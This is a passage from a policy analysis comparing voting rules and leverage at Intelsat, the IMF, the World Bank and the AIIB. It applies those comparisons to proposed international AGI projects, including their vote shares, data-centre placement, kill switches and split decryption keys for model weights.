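The founders gave the smaller members some protection. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member, Comsat, plus 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 percent at the start. Comsat therefore needed partners, and the Western Europeans could block such a decision if they voted together. Under the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1966), a quorum required the largest member's votes plus 8.5 points, so Comsat could not hold a valid meeting by itself. But nothing could pass against Comsat's wishes, and it could decide ordinary matters with its own votes.

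European governments accepted these terms only as a temporary arrangement. The 1964 agreement called for a conference on permanent rules, which opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted, with long breaks, until May 1971. The new treaty opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the 1964 agreement. The United Nations' text of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) gives 12 February 1973 as the date it came into force, 60 days after two thirds of the members had accepted it.

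| | Temporary rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share | 61% at first, with a floor of 50.6% | Below 40% within a few years, about a quarter by the early 1980s |
| Basis for shares | Forecast traffic | Measured use of the satellites |
| Most votes one board member can cast | No limit | 40% |
| Important board decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Two thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors except three |
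| Bodies in which every member has one vote | None | Two, one for governments and one for the investing companies and authorities |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |

The new board rules ended the US veto. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still stop a proposal from getting two thirds of the votes. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes those supporters had. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to oppose a proposal with it to be sure of blocking it.

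### Tying votes to use

The most important change was that shares now followed use. The *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) give the example of a member that has a 3 percent share but accounts for 4 percent of the traffic. It buys another 1 percent, and a member whose share exceeds its use gives up the same amount. Under the final rules, Intelsat repeated this adjustment regularly, so members did not have to negotiate a new distribution every time their economies grew.

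The principle almost guaranteed that the United States would lose its majority. Each country counts only its own end of an international call, so even a country involved in every such call would account for only half the use, unless it also sent domestic traffic through the satellites. As other countries built ground stations and started calling each other, the US share was bound to fall further.

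The United States could also hardly call it unfair to base shares on use. Members with larger shares had more votes but also paid more for the next satellites. When Comsat's share fell, other members paid it for what they took over. Small members still needed special treatment, because some of them hardly used the system. They had pressed for "more than a token" of membership, and the United States agreed to a minimum share of 0.05 percent.

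### Why did the United States accept?

The United States could have stalled, because the temporary rules gave it a permanent majority and stayed in force until members agreed on new ones. It did not, probably for several reasons.

First, Intelsat's dominant member needed the other members' cooperation for the system to work. A satellite over the Atlantic is of little use unless someone in Europe builds a ground station and sends calls through it. European telephone authorities decided how to route their calls and owned parts of the undersea cables that competed with the satellites, so they could hold back traffic without leaving Intelsat.

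The United States also wanted one global system rather than several, and European governments were planning their own satellites. These plans gave Europe less leverage than they seemed to, because Europe had no reliable rocket and depended on American launches. US officials disagreed about how far to help. At one point Comsat recommended voting for a European regional system, while a government official was inclined to refuse.

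The United States eventually gave way on votes but tried to keep control over competition. A State Department document written after October 1970 sets out the US position on Article XIV of the new Intelsat treaty, which dealt with separate regional systems. On the US reading, countries proposing such a system would have to persuade two thirds of Intelsat's members that it would not cause the organisation significant economic harm. The department recognised that this reading limited an earlier US promise to launch European satellites.

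The United States launched the Franco-German Symphonie satellite in 1974 on the condition that it would not compete commercially with Intelsat. This pressure may have strengthened Europe's outside option in the long run. European governments built their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Finally, the concession was gradual. Comsat stayed on as manager for six years after the treaty took effect, and American companies kept winning most of the contracts to build satellites, so the United States did not immediately lose its technical lead when it lost its formal majority.

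Lipscy's theory explains part of the Intelsat case well. Other members had alternatives, and Intelsat adjusted. But those members also controlled the other end of every call, which Intelsat could not do without. Neither the IMF nor the World Bank depends on China or Brazil in that way.

Intelsat's later history also fits the theory. Competition had given the junior members more votes, but it eventually left them with no need to govern the institution. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* describes how private satellite companies were competing strongly with Intelsat by the late 1980s. By 2000, private satellites and fibre-optic cables had spread so far that members decided to privatise it, which they did in 2001.

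### Did the AIIB take business from the World Bank?

A new bank gives its members leverage only if they are willing to use it. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025), in *Strategic Evaluations*, point out that 27 of the AIIB's 57 founders were World Bank borrowers, and that those 27 account for 82 percent of the combined GDP of all World Bank borrowers. Losing their business would matter to the World Bank.

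The same three political scientists had estimated in 2023 how much business the AIIB's founders took away from the World Bank. They counted new World Bank infrastructure projects in 155 countries from 1992 to 2019, including 31 founders that had borrowed from the bank. Founders and other countries had already been following different trends before the AIIB opened in 2016, so a simple before-and-after comparison of the two groups would not work. They therefore used a statistical model to predict how many projects each founder would have had without the AIIB, based on the founder's own history, other countries' projects, and hidden trends that many countries shared.

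AIIB founders took on about 0.66 fewer World Bank projects a year than the model predicted, a drop of roughly 22 percent. A placebo test treated the AIIB as if it had opened in 2014. If founders had already been turning away from the World Bank for other reasons, an effect should have appeared in 2014 and 2015, but it was close to zero until the real opening.

Founders of the AIIB took fewer World Bank infrastructure projects, but not fewer in areas such as health and education, which the AIIB did not yet finance. The infrastructure drop also appeared among founders that had not borrowed from the AIIB, so they were not just switching lenders. Some may have wanted to avoid the World Bank's long approval process, and others may have been signalling that they wanted it to change.

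The effect was strongest in 2017, weaker in 2018, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in 2019. The researchers stopped there because the pandemic disrupted lending in 2020. The amount founders borrowed for infrastructure did not clearly fall, which suggests that some took fewer but larger loans. The World Bank probably lost some projects to the AIIB for a while, but a loss this small and brief gave its members little reason to hand over votes.

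### Kinder ratings for the founders

The World Bank could try to win founders back more quietly, by giving their projects better ratings. *Strategic Evaluations* tests whether it did. When a project ends, bank staff rate it on a six-point scale, and the bank's Independent Evaluation Group then reviews the rating. The test covered 3,192 projects in 138 countries that staff evaluated between 2007 and 2020.

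After 2016, staff rated founders' projects about 0.11 points higher than would otherwise be expected, a small difference that was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Founders were not clearly more likely to get a rating of at least "moderately satisfactory", the threshold that matters most for a project's reputation. As in the earlier work, countries that joined the AIIB later showed no similar advantage.

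The result was clearer for projects financed by the International Development Association, where founders' ratings rose by about 0.2 points. Past results affect how much money the association gives a country, so a better rating can bring in more. There was no clear effect on other projects. This counts slightly against the theory, because richer borrowers such as Indonesia can more easily find other lenders and should have had more leverage. Qian and colleagues can reply that the bank had no reason to inflate ratings that would not bring a country any money.

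They also looked at how often the Independent Evaluation Group lowered the staff's rating. In its desk reviews, founders' projects fared about the same as everyone else's. In its more thorough field reviews, founders' projects were about 37 percentage points less likely to have their rating lowered. That is a very large effect, given that the group lowered the rating in 49 percent of all field reviews. But the estimate rests on only about 350 projects, which the group did not choose at random.

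Interviews with three World Bank economists were similarly mixed. Two thought competition from the AIIB could plausibly affect ratings, and one of them said lending staff were under more pressure to lend. The third, who had left the bank, knew of no such cases. Founders' ratings might also have risen because their projects improved. The evidence is suggestive, but it does not establish that the World Bank had a policy of favouring founders.

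### Cold votes from the US director

The US government reacted differently from the bank's staff. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) examines how the US director voted on 5,254 World Bank project proposals from 2004 to 2019. The director supported 91.7 percent of them, abstained on 6.6 percent and opposed 1.4 percent. The main analysis covers the 73 countries on which the US position varied, including 19 AIIB founders.

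After 2016 the US director became less likely to support projects in founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) that usually voted with the United States at the UN. Support for founders that already voted with it less often did not clearly change. The pattern remained in the data without China, whose projects the United States had supported only about 40 percent of the time. It did not appear for countries that joined the bank later, after the United States had stopped publicly opposing it.

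Qian and colleagues compare this to how people punish disloyalty more harshly in friends than in strangers. An unsupportive vote reminds a friendly government that it has privileges to lose, whereas punishing a less friendly one might only push it closer to China. Votes became less supportive mainly on projects outside infrastructure, where founders still needed the World Bank.

Congress requires the US director to oppose or abstain on many kinds of loan, which complicates this interpretation. Qian and colleagues argue that these rules mostly target countries rather than types of project, so they would not explain why infrastructure was different. Two other research groups, looking at several development banks together, found that the United States was *more* likely to support countries that had joined Chinese initiatives. The difference may come from the choice of banks and countries, but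 it is a reason not to rely too heavily on evidence from 19 founders.

In any case, the punishment was mild, since about 99 percent of the proposals that the United States declined to support still went ahead. A disapproving vote that changes nothing does little to deter a junior member with a good alternative from joining a rival bank.

### Did Chinese money soften World Bank conditions?

China had been lending directly to developing countries long before it founded the AIIB, and this lending may have affected the World Bank more than the new bank did. Diego Hernandez found in 2017 that African countries receiving Chinese aid got World Bank loans with fewer conditions. This may be because a government with another offer can refuse demanding terms, but China may also have favoured governments that would have got lighter terms anyway.

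Chris Humphrey and Katharina Michaelowa found less of an effect, concluding that Chinese finance had not been a "game changer" for World Bank lending in Africa. Alexandra Zeitz found that the bank gave countries with more Chinese aid a larger share of infrastructure projects, which suggests that it tried to compete by offering what China offered. These results are compatible, since the World Bank could keep its clients because it adjusted what it lent for and how many conditions it attached.

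The AIIB had no clear effect on conditions. Its founding members did not get tougher conditions after 2016, as they might have if the United States had wanted to punish them seriously. There was only weak evidence that they got lighter ones.

### The renminbi joins the IMF's basket

China's clearest symbolic gain came at the IMF, where its outside options were weakest. On 30 November 2015 the Executive Board agreed that the renminbi would join the dollar, euro, yen and pound in the SDR basket from 1 October 2016. The renminbi's initial weight was 10.92 percent, more than the yen's or the pound's, and the Board raised it to 12.28 percent in a 2022 review.

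The IMF requires a currency in the basket to come from a major exporter and to be "freely usable", meaning widely used for international payments and traded in the main currency markets. China had met the first requirement by the previous review, in 2010, but the IMF judged that its currency was not yet freely usable. Before the 2015 decision, China opened its bond market further to foreign central banks and changed how it set the daily exchange rate.

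The IMF decided to add the renminbi to its SDR basket five months after the AIIB treaty was signed and 18 days before Congress approved the 2010 reform. The decision may have been partly compensation for the delay in that reform. But China had also changed its policies to meet published criteria, and the US government had said it would support adding the renminbi if it met them. The decision needed only 70 percent of the votes, so the US could not veto it alone.

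Entry into the basket brought China prestige and may have encouraged some central banks to hold renminbi. It was much easier to agree on than a larger quota because it left every member's voting share unchanged, including China's.

### Which outside options moved anything?

| Outside option | What changed | Evidence that it was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's threat to withhold aid money | More votes at the World Bank | Fairly strong |
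| Cables, control of telephone traffic and planned European satellites | The US majority and veto in Intelsat ended | Fairly strong, though other members' cooperation mattered as much |
| Direct Chinese lending | Fewer World Bank conditions, more infrastructure projects | Moderate |
| AIIB | Somewhat kinder project ratings | Weak |
| AIIB | More World Bank votes for China in 2018 | Weak |
| BRICS reserve arrangement | No visible change in IMF votes or terms | – |

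China's 2018 gain in World Bank votes comes closest to a case of a member winning votes through a rival bank. It came only two years after the AIIB opened, and China could plausibly have put its money there instead. But the Trump administration backed the capital increase in return for the World Bank's agreement to charge richer borrowers, including China, more for loans and to restrain staff pay. INET puts the total shift in votes from the 2018 reform at only 0.5 percentage points. China gained more than that, so other developing countries probably lost votes as a group.

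Better terms are easier to obtain than a larger voting share because the dominant member does not have to give up its veto, and because staff can offer them one country at a time. Qian and colleagues add that a visible reward for founding a rival would encourage other countries to do the same. A better project rating is a much less visible reward than a larger voting share. An institution that wants to keep a dissatisfied member therefore has good reason to offer it better terms before offering it more votes.

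## How would proposed joint AI projects divide votes and control?

The founders of a joint AI project could write its voting rules without having to take votes from existing members. They would also have to decide where to put the computers and who could switch them off, questions that hardly arise at a bank.

The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that includes a draft treaty for a US-led project modelled on Intelsat. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would instead leave the work to companies whose shares people and governments anywhere could buy. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy,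 Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) examines what it would take for US allies to build their own advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who votes | What they decide | Who holds the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Countries, by equity, with 52% for the United States | Everything, with a higher threshold for major decisions | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
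| Bostrom | Shareholders, who may include governments | Company policy, within rules set by the host government | The company, ideally with data centres in several countries |
| MAGIC | Not specified | Not specified | One secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore |
| Leicht | Coalition governments, with no formula for dividing votes | Not specified, though technical leaders would run the project | The project, with data centres across the coalition |

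### Who gets a vote in Forethought's design?

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world's most advanced chips depend on their companies. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Forethought assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China could be an ordinary member.

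Votes follow equity, which the draft divides as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States.
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together.
- 10 percent for countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train the most powerful models without permission or attack members. Half of this is split equally between countries and half by population.
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries can vote.

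The eight junior founders' 15 percent would average 1.9 percent each, but the note gives no breakdown by country. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment get a seat on the board of governors, and New Zealand would fall far below that threshold if the eight divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies.

Founders also have to pay for their equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight junior founders would together pay about $150 billion of that, or somewhat more if investors also had to cover the shares the project gives away.

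The free shares would be small for any one country. India would get about 1 percent because of its population, and Tuvalu about 0.03 percent, which is close to its share of IMF votes. It is unclear whether these shares would carry votes. The rule that votes follow equity suggests they would, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

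### What could the United States decide alone?

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could pass anything that needs a simple majority, even if every other member objected. A simple majority is enough for every decision that the draft treaty does not list as major, presumably including budgets and senior appointments. The major decisions are:

- which company or companies build the AI;
- limits on the goals and loyalties that developers give it, for example to stop it from serving one country or person;
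- when to deploy a model or release its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone with enough computers run it;
- whether to pass the project's intellectual property to private companies;
- whether to turn away an applicant, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- enforcement of the project's agreements, and amendments to the treaty.

The list covers deploying a finished model but not training the next one. This gap is significant because a model could do a great deal of AI research inside the project before anyone deployed it. The draft partly fills the gap by requiring development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety rules that members would have to approve by a two-thirds vote. The other members' say over training would depend on what that policy contained.

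In the main proposal, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders can block it. To pass one, the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders. If those eight held equal shares, the United States and five of them would have only 61.4 percent of the votes, so they would also need about 5.3 percent from countries outside the founding group.

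The founder requirement protects the junior founders much better than the vote threshold does. To block a decision by votes alone, opponents would need more than a third of all votes, which is over two thirds of the votes the United States does not hold. The eight junior founders together hold less than half the votes they would need.

None of this lets the junior members make the United States do anything, because its 52 percent is also enough to block every major decision, including enforcement. If the United States broke the rules, the other members could not enforce them against it, even if they all voted to.

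The draft treaty is also weaker than the proposal it is meant to carry out, because its voting clause requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but not the founders' agreement. This may just be a simplification, since Forethought calls the text a plain English draft. But without the founder requirement, control over major decisions depends on how the project counts votes.

### How company shares change the count

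Shares held by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent of the equity for sale, and the countries were in good standing and could vote, only the remaining 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, would then have 52/77, or 67.5 percent, of the votes, which is more than two thirds.

| Who votes besides the nine founders | Equity that carries votes (points) | US share of votes (%) | Eight junior founders' share (%) | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
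|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that bought all 23 points, and countries in good standing | 100 | 52.0 | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| Countries that bought all 23 points | 90 | 57.8 | 16.7 | 8.0 |
| Countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5 | 19.5 | None |
| No one | 67 | 77.6 | 22.4 | None |

Once 22 points carry no votes, the United States has two thirds of the vote by itself, with 52 of the remaining 78 points. If the shares of countries in good standing carry no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for this to happen.

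That outcome is quite likely. Forethought wants companies to invest, both to raise the large amount of capital the project needs and to win over the private sector. Its draft treaty invites companies worth more than a trillion dollars, most of which are American. The United States might not have to wait for these companies to invest. The 23 points go on sale in stages, so none would carry votes on the day the project opened, unless the rules counted unsold equity in the total.

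Under the main proposal, the United States would still need the support of five other founders for a major decision, but the draft treaty's wording would let it choose the company, deploy a model or amend the treaty by itself. An amendment could remove the other members' remaining protections.

One remedy is to require two thirds of all equity, voting or not, for major decisions. The United States would then always need another 14.7 points. But this threshold could easily be too high. If only the nine founders could vote, they would hold 67 points and need 66.7, so almost any one of them could block a decision. Writing the founder requirement into the treaty would be simpler.

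### Data centres and shutdown switches

Votes are little use to the junior members if the United States can take over the computers and ignore the board. Forethought worries that this could happen, for example through the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists, and therefore adds three safeguards that do not depend on votes.

The simplest safeguard is to put half of the computing power in other founding countries. If the US government seized the data centres on its soil, it would get only half of the machines, and the other countries could keep working with the rest. This requires no new technology, but half might be enough for the United States, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Whoever had a copy of the weights could do a lot with the US half alone. Spreading the machines out also gives spies more data centres to break into.

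The leaders of all founding members would also have access to "kill switches" that shut the data centres down. These would make seizing the data centres less attractive to the United States, which might capture machines that no longer worked. The proposal does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand, or anyone who stole its codes, could stop a trillion-dollar project. If several founders had to act together, stolen codes or a rash decision would be less dangerous, but the United States could prevent a shutdown by persuading a few founders not to act.

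Bostrom suggests a way to set that number precisely. Each country uses a cryptographic key to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals, and the machines keep running only as long as enough messages arrive. If the eight junior founders held keys and the machines needed five messages, any four founders could stop the machines by staying silent. Four founders could also block a major decision under Forethought's main proposal.

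Neither proposal shows that such a switch would still work if the host government tried to disable it. The United States would hold the machines and have engineers who know how they work, so it could try to remove the switch, fake the messages or replace the parts that check them. It could also copy the weights before the others noticed. To be hard to remove, the switch would probably have to be built into the chips, and the companies that design the leading AI chips are mostly American.

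Getting countries to agree to these switches may be harder than building them. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept foreign switches in its data centres. It offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. A junior founder could then withdraw its contribution but could no longer stop the rest of the project.

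### Splitting the key to the model

As a third safeguard, the project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the model weights and split the decryption key among the nine founders, so that six of them would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, as one way to do this.

For example, suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number, 7. Someone picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

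To require six people instead of two, the method uses a more complicated curve, which takes six points to pin down:

y = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The coefficients a₁ to a₅ are random. Each of the nine founders gets one point, and six points are enough to work out the whole curve, including the secret. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that five points reveal nothing about the secret. The secret would be the key to the encrypted weights, because the weights are too large to share out conveniently this way.

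This gives the junior founders more than a veto, because every founder holds one piece, whatever its equity, and any six of the other seven could unlock the model without the United States. The United States would probably insist on changing this, for instance by requiring its own piece every time.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects a model only in storage. To run a model, a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. Specialised chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but a government with physical access and plenty of time is much harder to stop than an ordinary hacker. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but it is far too slow for models of this size.

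The company that trains the model is another weak point, because it has the weights before anyone encrypts them. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. All three are American or have an American owner, so the US government could pressure them directly. The safeguards would work much better against a sudden seizure of a finished model than against a government that had quietly obtained a copy during training.

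### Shares instead of votes for governments

Bostrom worries that a newly invented organisation can't be trusted to hold together once AGI is close. So in his model, one or more companies would develop AGI under ordinary corporate law, and investors everywhere, including rival governments, could buy stakes in them. He says the existing industry is already close to this.

A government could own a large stake, perhaps capped at 20 percent per country. But the stake might come with little control, because Bostrom also allows for different classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company has a million shares, of which 990,000 carry one vote each and 10,000 carry 1,000 each. Whoever owns those 10,000 shares has 1 percent of the company and 91 percent of the votes. The company's founders could hold the high-vote shares, or the company could offer them to countries that sign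 up to rules on responsible AI.

The United States would keep a veto even without shares, because as the host government it could ban a product or halt development until the company met its safety standards. Bostrom proposes that it promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could regulate the company's products in their own markets and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

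Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a national US project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people from ownership. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, he puts global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and a US national project at 0.96. The comparison is less relevant to Forethought's design, which gives a tenth of its equity to countries in good standing whether or not they can afford to invest. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model.

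### A single laboratory for the world

MAGIC would build its laboratory in a neutral country to avoid having a dominant host. Its members would ban anyone else from training models with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. The laboratory would be under "democratic oversight", according to a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023).

Neither paper gives rules for electing its proposed project's leaders or settling disputes. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside whether their plan is politically feasible, and suggest that security may require that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A junior member could therefore give up its own advanced AI in return for a share of the benefits, without knowing whether it would have a vote, see the research, or help decide what sharing the benefits "equitably"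 means.

### A project without the United States

Leicht proposes a coalition that excludes the United States. It would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia and spend about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it on computing power. Only coalition members would have full voting rights. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access to the models, but they would rank "one rung below" members. A small group of leading researchers would run the project like a private company, and each government would appoint a "czar" to deal with them.

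The plan has no formula for votes, and it might produce a different dominant member. If votes followed money, the European Union would have a large majority over Canada and Australia, although its 27 governments would first have to agree among themselves. Leicht is more concerned about members leaving. Governments would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they could not take back, and would lose their initial stake if they left early.

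The United States would also have leverage over such a project, because the coalition would have to buy about three million advanced chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten in response to withhold the European machines and materials that the chip industry needs. He calls this "highly risky" and doubts that governments will ever attempt the plan.

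European governments have started a much smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a joint laboratory founded by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland with the European Commission. It will combine public computing power with private money, including €800 million committed over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

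That is several hundred times less than Leicht thinks a serious attempt would cost, so the laboratory is unlikely to give its members an alternative to US models soon. But Germany and the Netherlands are also founders in Forethought's design. Even a modest laboratory would give them trained staff and some experience of working together before any negotiation with the US government.

### Why accept a US majority?

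Forethought defends the US majority mainly on grounds of feasibility. The United States leads in AI, and the likely alternative to a joint project is a project the United States controls completely. Compared with that, a junior founder with 2 percent of the votes and a quarter of a veto has gained some influence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that other countries can get most of the benefits by influencing only a few decisions, while the United States makes the rest quickly and without much bureaucracy.

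The United States would gain too, since other members would share the cost, supply talent and secure its access to chips. Forethought calls the founding group unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population", but sees no better option that the US government would accept.

The need to get US agreement is a good argument for giving the United States a large share of the votes, but a weaker one for giving it a majority. With 49 percent, the United States could block every major decision and pass ordinary ones with the support of a single average-sized junior founder. Needing that support would hardly slow the project down, but it would require the United States to persuade at least one other member. Nobody knows whether the United States would refuse 49 percent and accept 52, and its negotiators have good reason to say that it would.

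A deeper objection is that a US promise may not hold, however votes are divided. Leicht points to June 2026, when the US government used export controls to force the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic security reasons. Allies lost access without anyone in Washington seriously considering them. He concludes that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". The episode suggests that the US government can act faster than any board could meet. It does not prove that a joint project would fail, because the allies were customers and, unlike treaty members, had no formal say.

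Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, gives a related warning that tying Europe's economy to US laboratories is "a recipe for further capture". Bostrom thinks private owners would be better protection than a treaty, because wealthy and well-connected American shareholders would fight a government seizure of the company. He may be right about seizure, but those shareholders might be happy for their government to favour US customers over foreign ones.

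However, a country that turned down a junior seat because a US majority would leave it with little voting power could end up buying access to the same models with no votes at all. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole AI industry, and recommends that they keep valuable partnerships rather than try to be self-sufficient.

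Forethought advises the junior founders to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. Under the main proposal, four of them acting as a bloc could stop any major decision, so they would have good reason to keep coordinating after joining. But the bloc would be as vulnerable to side deals as blocking groups at the IMF are. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse.

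## How far does the comparison with a joint AI project hold?

The IMF's junior members could wait five years for a reform, partly because they could borrow elsewhere in the meantime. Members of a joint AI project would have less time and probably fewer alternatives. But some of them would supply chips or machinery essential to the project, which would give them leverage that few IMF borrowers have ever had.

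### What a five-year delay would mean

The 2010 reform took 61 months to go from agreement to effect, and AI changes much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

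At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 3.6). The table applies this formula to some of the waits at the IMF and Intelsat.

| Wait | Months | Growth in the length of task AI can complete |
|---|---|---|
| One six-month extension of the IMF's Sixteenth Review | 6 | about 3 times |
| Intelsat's conference on permanent rules | 27 | about 180 times |
| The Sixteenth Review so far | 36 | about 1,000 times |
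| The 2010 reform | 61 | about 126,000 times |

The first row is the more informative one, because by the end of even one routine extension, AI would have had time to learn to handle tasks three times as long as it could before. The larger figures are not forecasts. Multiplying 27 hours by 126,000 gives a task that would take one person about 1,700 working years, and the measure would probably stop being meaningful long before that.

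This comparison depends on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short. But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a treaty would go out of date.

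Forethought presents its draft treaty as an interim arrangement, like Intelsat's first agreement. Members would have to settle permanent rules within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years is almost as long as the IMF delay, and the period would start just when control of the project mattered most. Congress could easily cause delays again, because it would have to approve the US share of a trillion-dollar training run, about $520 billion.

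Speed therefore makes things much worse for a junior member that needs the rules to change, but it could help one that already has a veto. The United States could tolerate a deadlock at the IMF, but if the project had a rival close behind, even a three-month delay in deploying a model would hurt the project. The United States would then have a good reason to bargain with whoever was blocking the decision, but also a stronger reason to ignore the rules.

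### Giving up the right to build elsewhere

Emerging economies founded the AIIB and the NDB without leaving the World Bank or asking for its permission. Members of Forethought's proposed project would not have that freedom. The draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of Forethought's note, would let them train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations only if the project approved and they accepted oversight to make sure the model could not do much AI research by itself.

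The draft does not list this approval among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant or refuse it alone, for example by turning down a Japanese laboratory and approving an American one.

Leaving would also be harder. The IMF's Articles guarantee the right to withdraw, while the draft AI treaty has no withdrawal clause. A country that left and trained a large model without permission would lose its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade. It would also lose the right to buy the most advanced chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership.

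These differences put a junior member in a worse position than at the IMF. If Lipscy is right that members gain influence where they have good outside options, the differences should also make voting shares slow to shift.

The problem is hard to fix because a temporary monopoly is one of the project's main aims. Forethought wants the developer to be able to slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. The developer could not count on that if members could easily leave and build their own AI. But the monopoly may not be worth what members give up for it. The note's author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to keep AI under control. If they are, junior members would gain much less from giving up their alternatives.

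### What alternatives would remain?

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative for a government to take away. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House had left open models out of its framework for AI developers, including China's Kimi K3 and Qwen.

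On METR's trend, a model six months behind the leading models can handle tasks about a third as long as they can. Such a model is good enough for many purposes, but using it gives a country no say over what comes next, and the supply of these models depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Countries also need chips to run them. The United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan (2026) cites in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

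A second alternative is for middle powers to build their own AI, as Leicht proposes and as the new European laboratory may begin to do. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In June 2026 the European Commission set out plans for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and related technology over a decade, but it did not settle who would pay. The plans would triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which is at least as long as the IMF delay, and AI will keep advancing in the meantime.

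Many governments are also working separately. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, puts the total at about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries, which probably spreads the money thinly. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of racing to match the Americans. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost. Her advice makes sense for a hospital, but less so for a defence ministry whose opponents have the better model.

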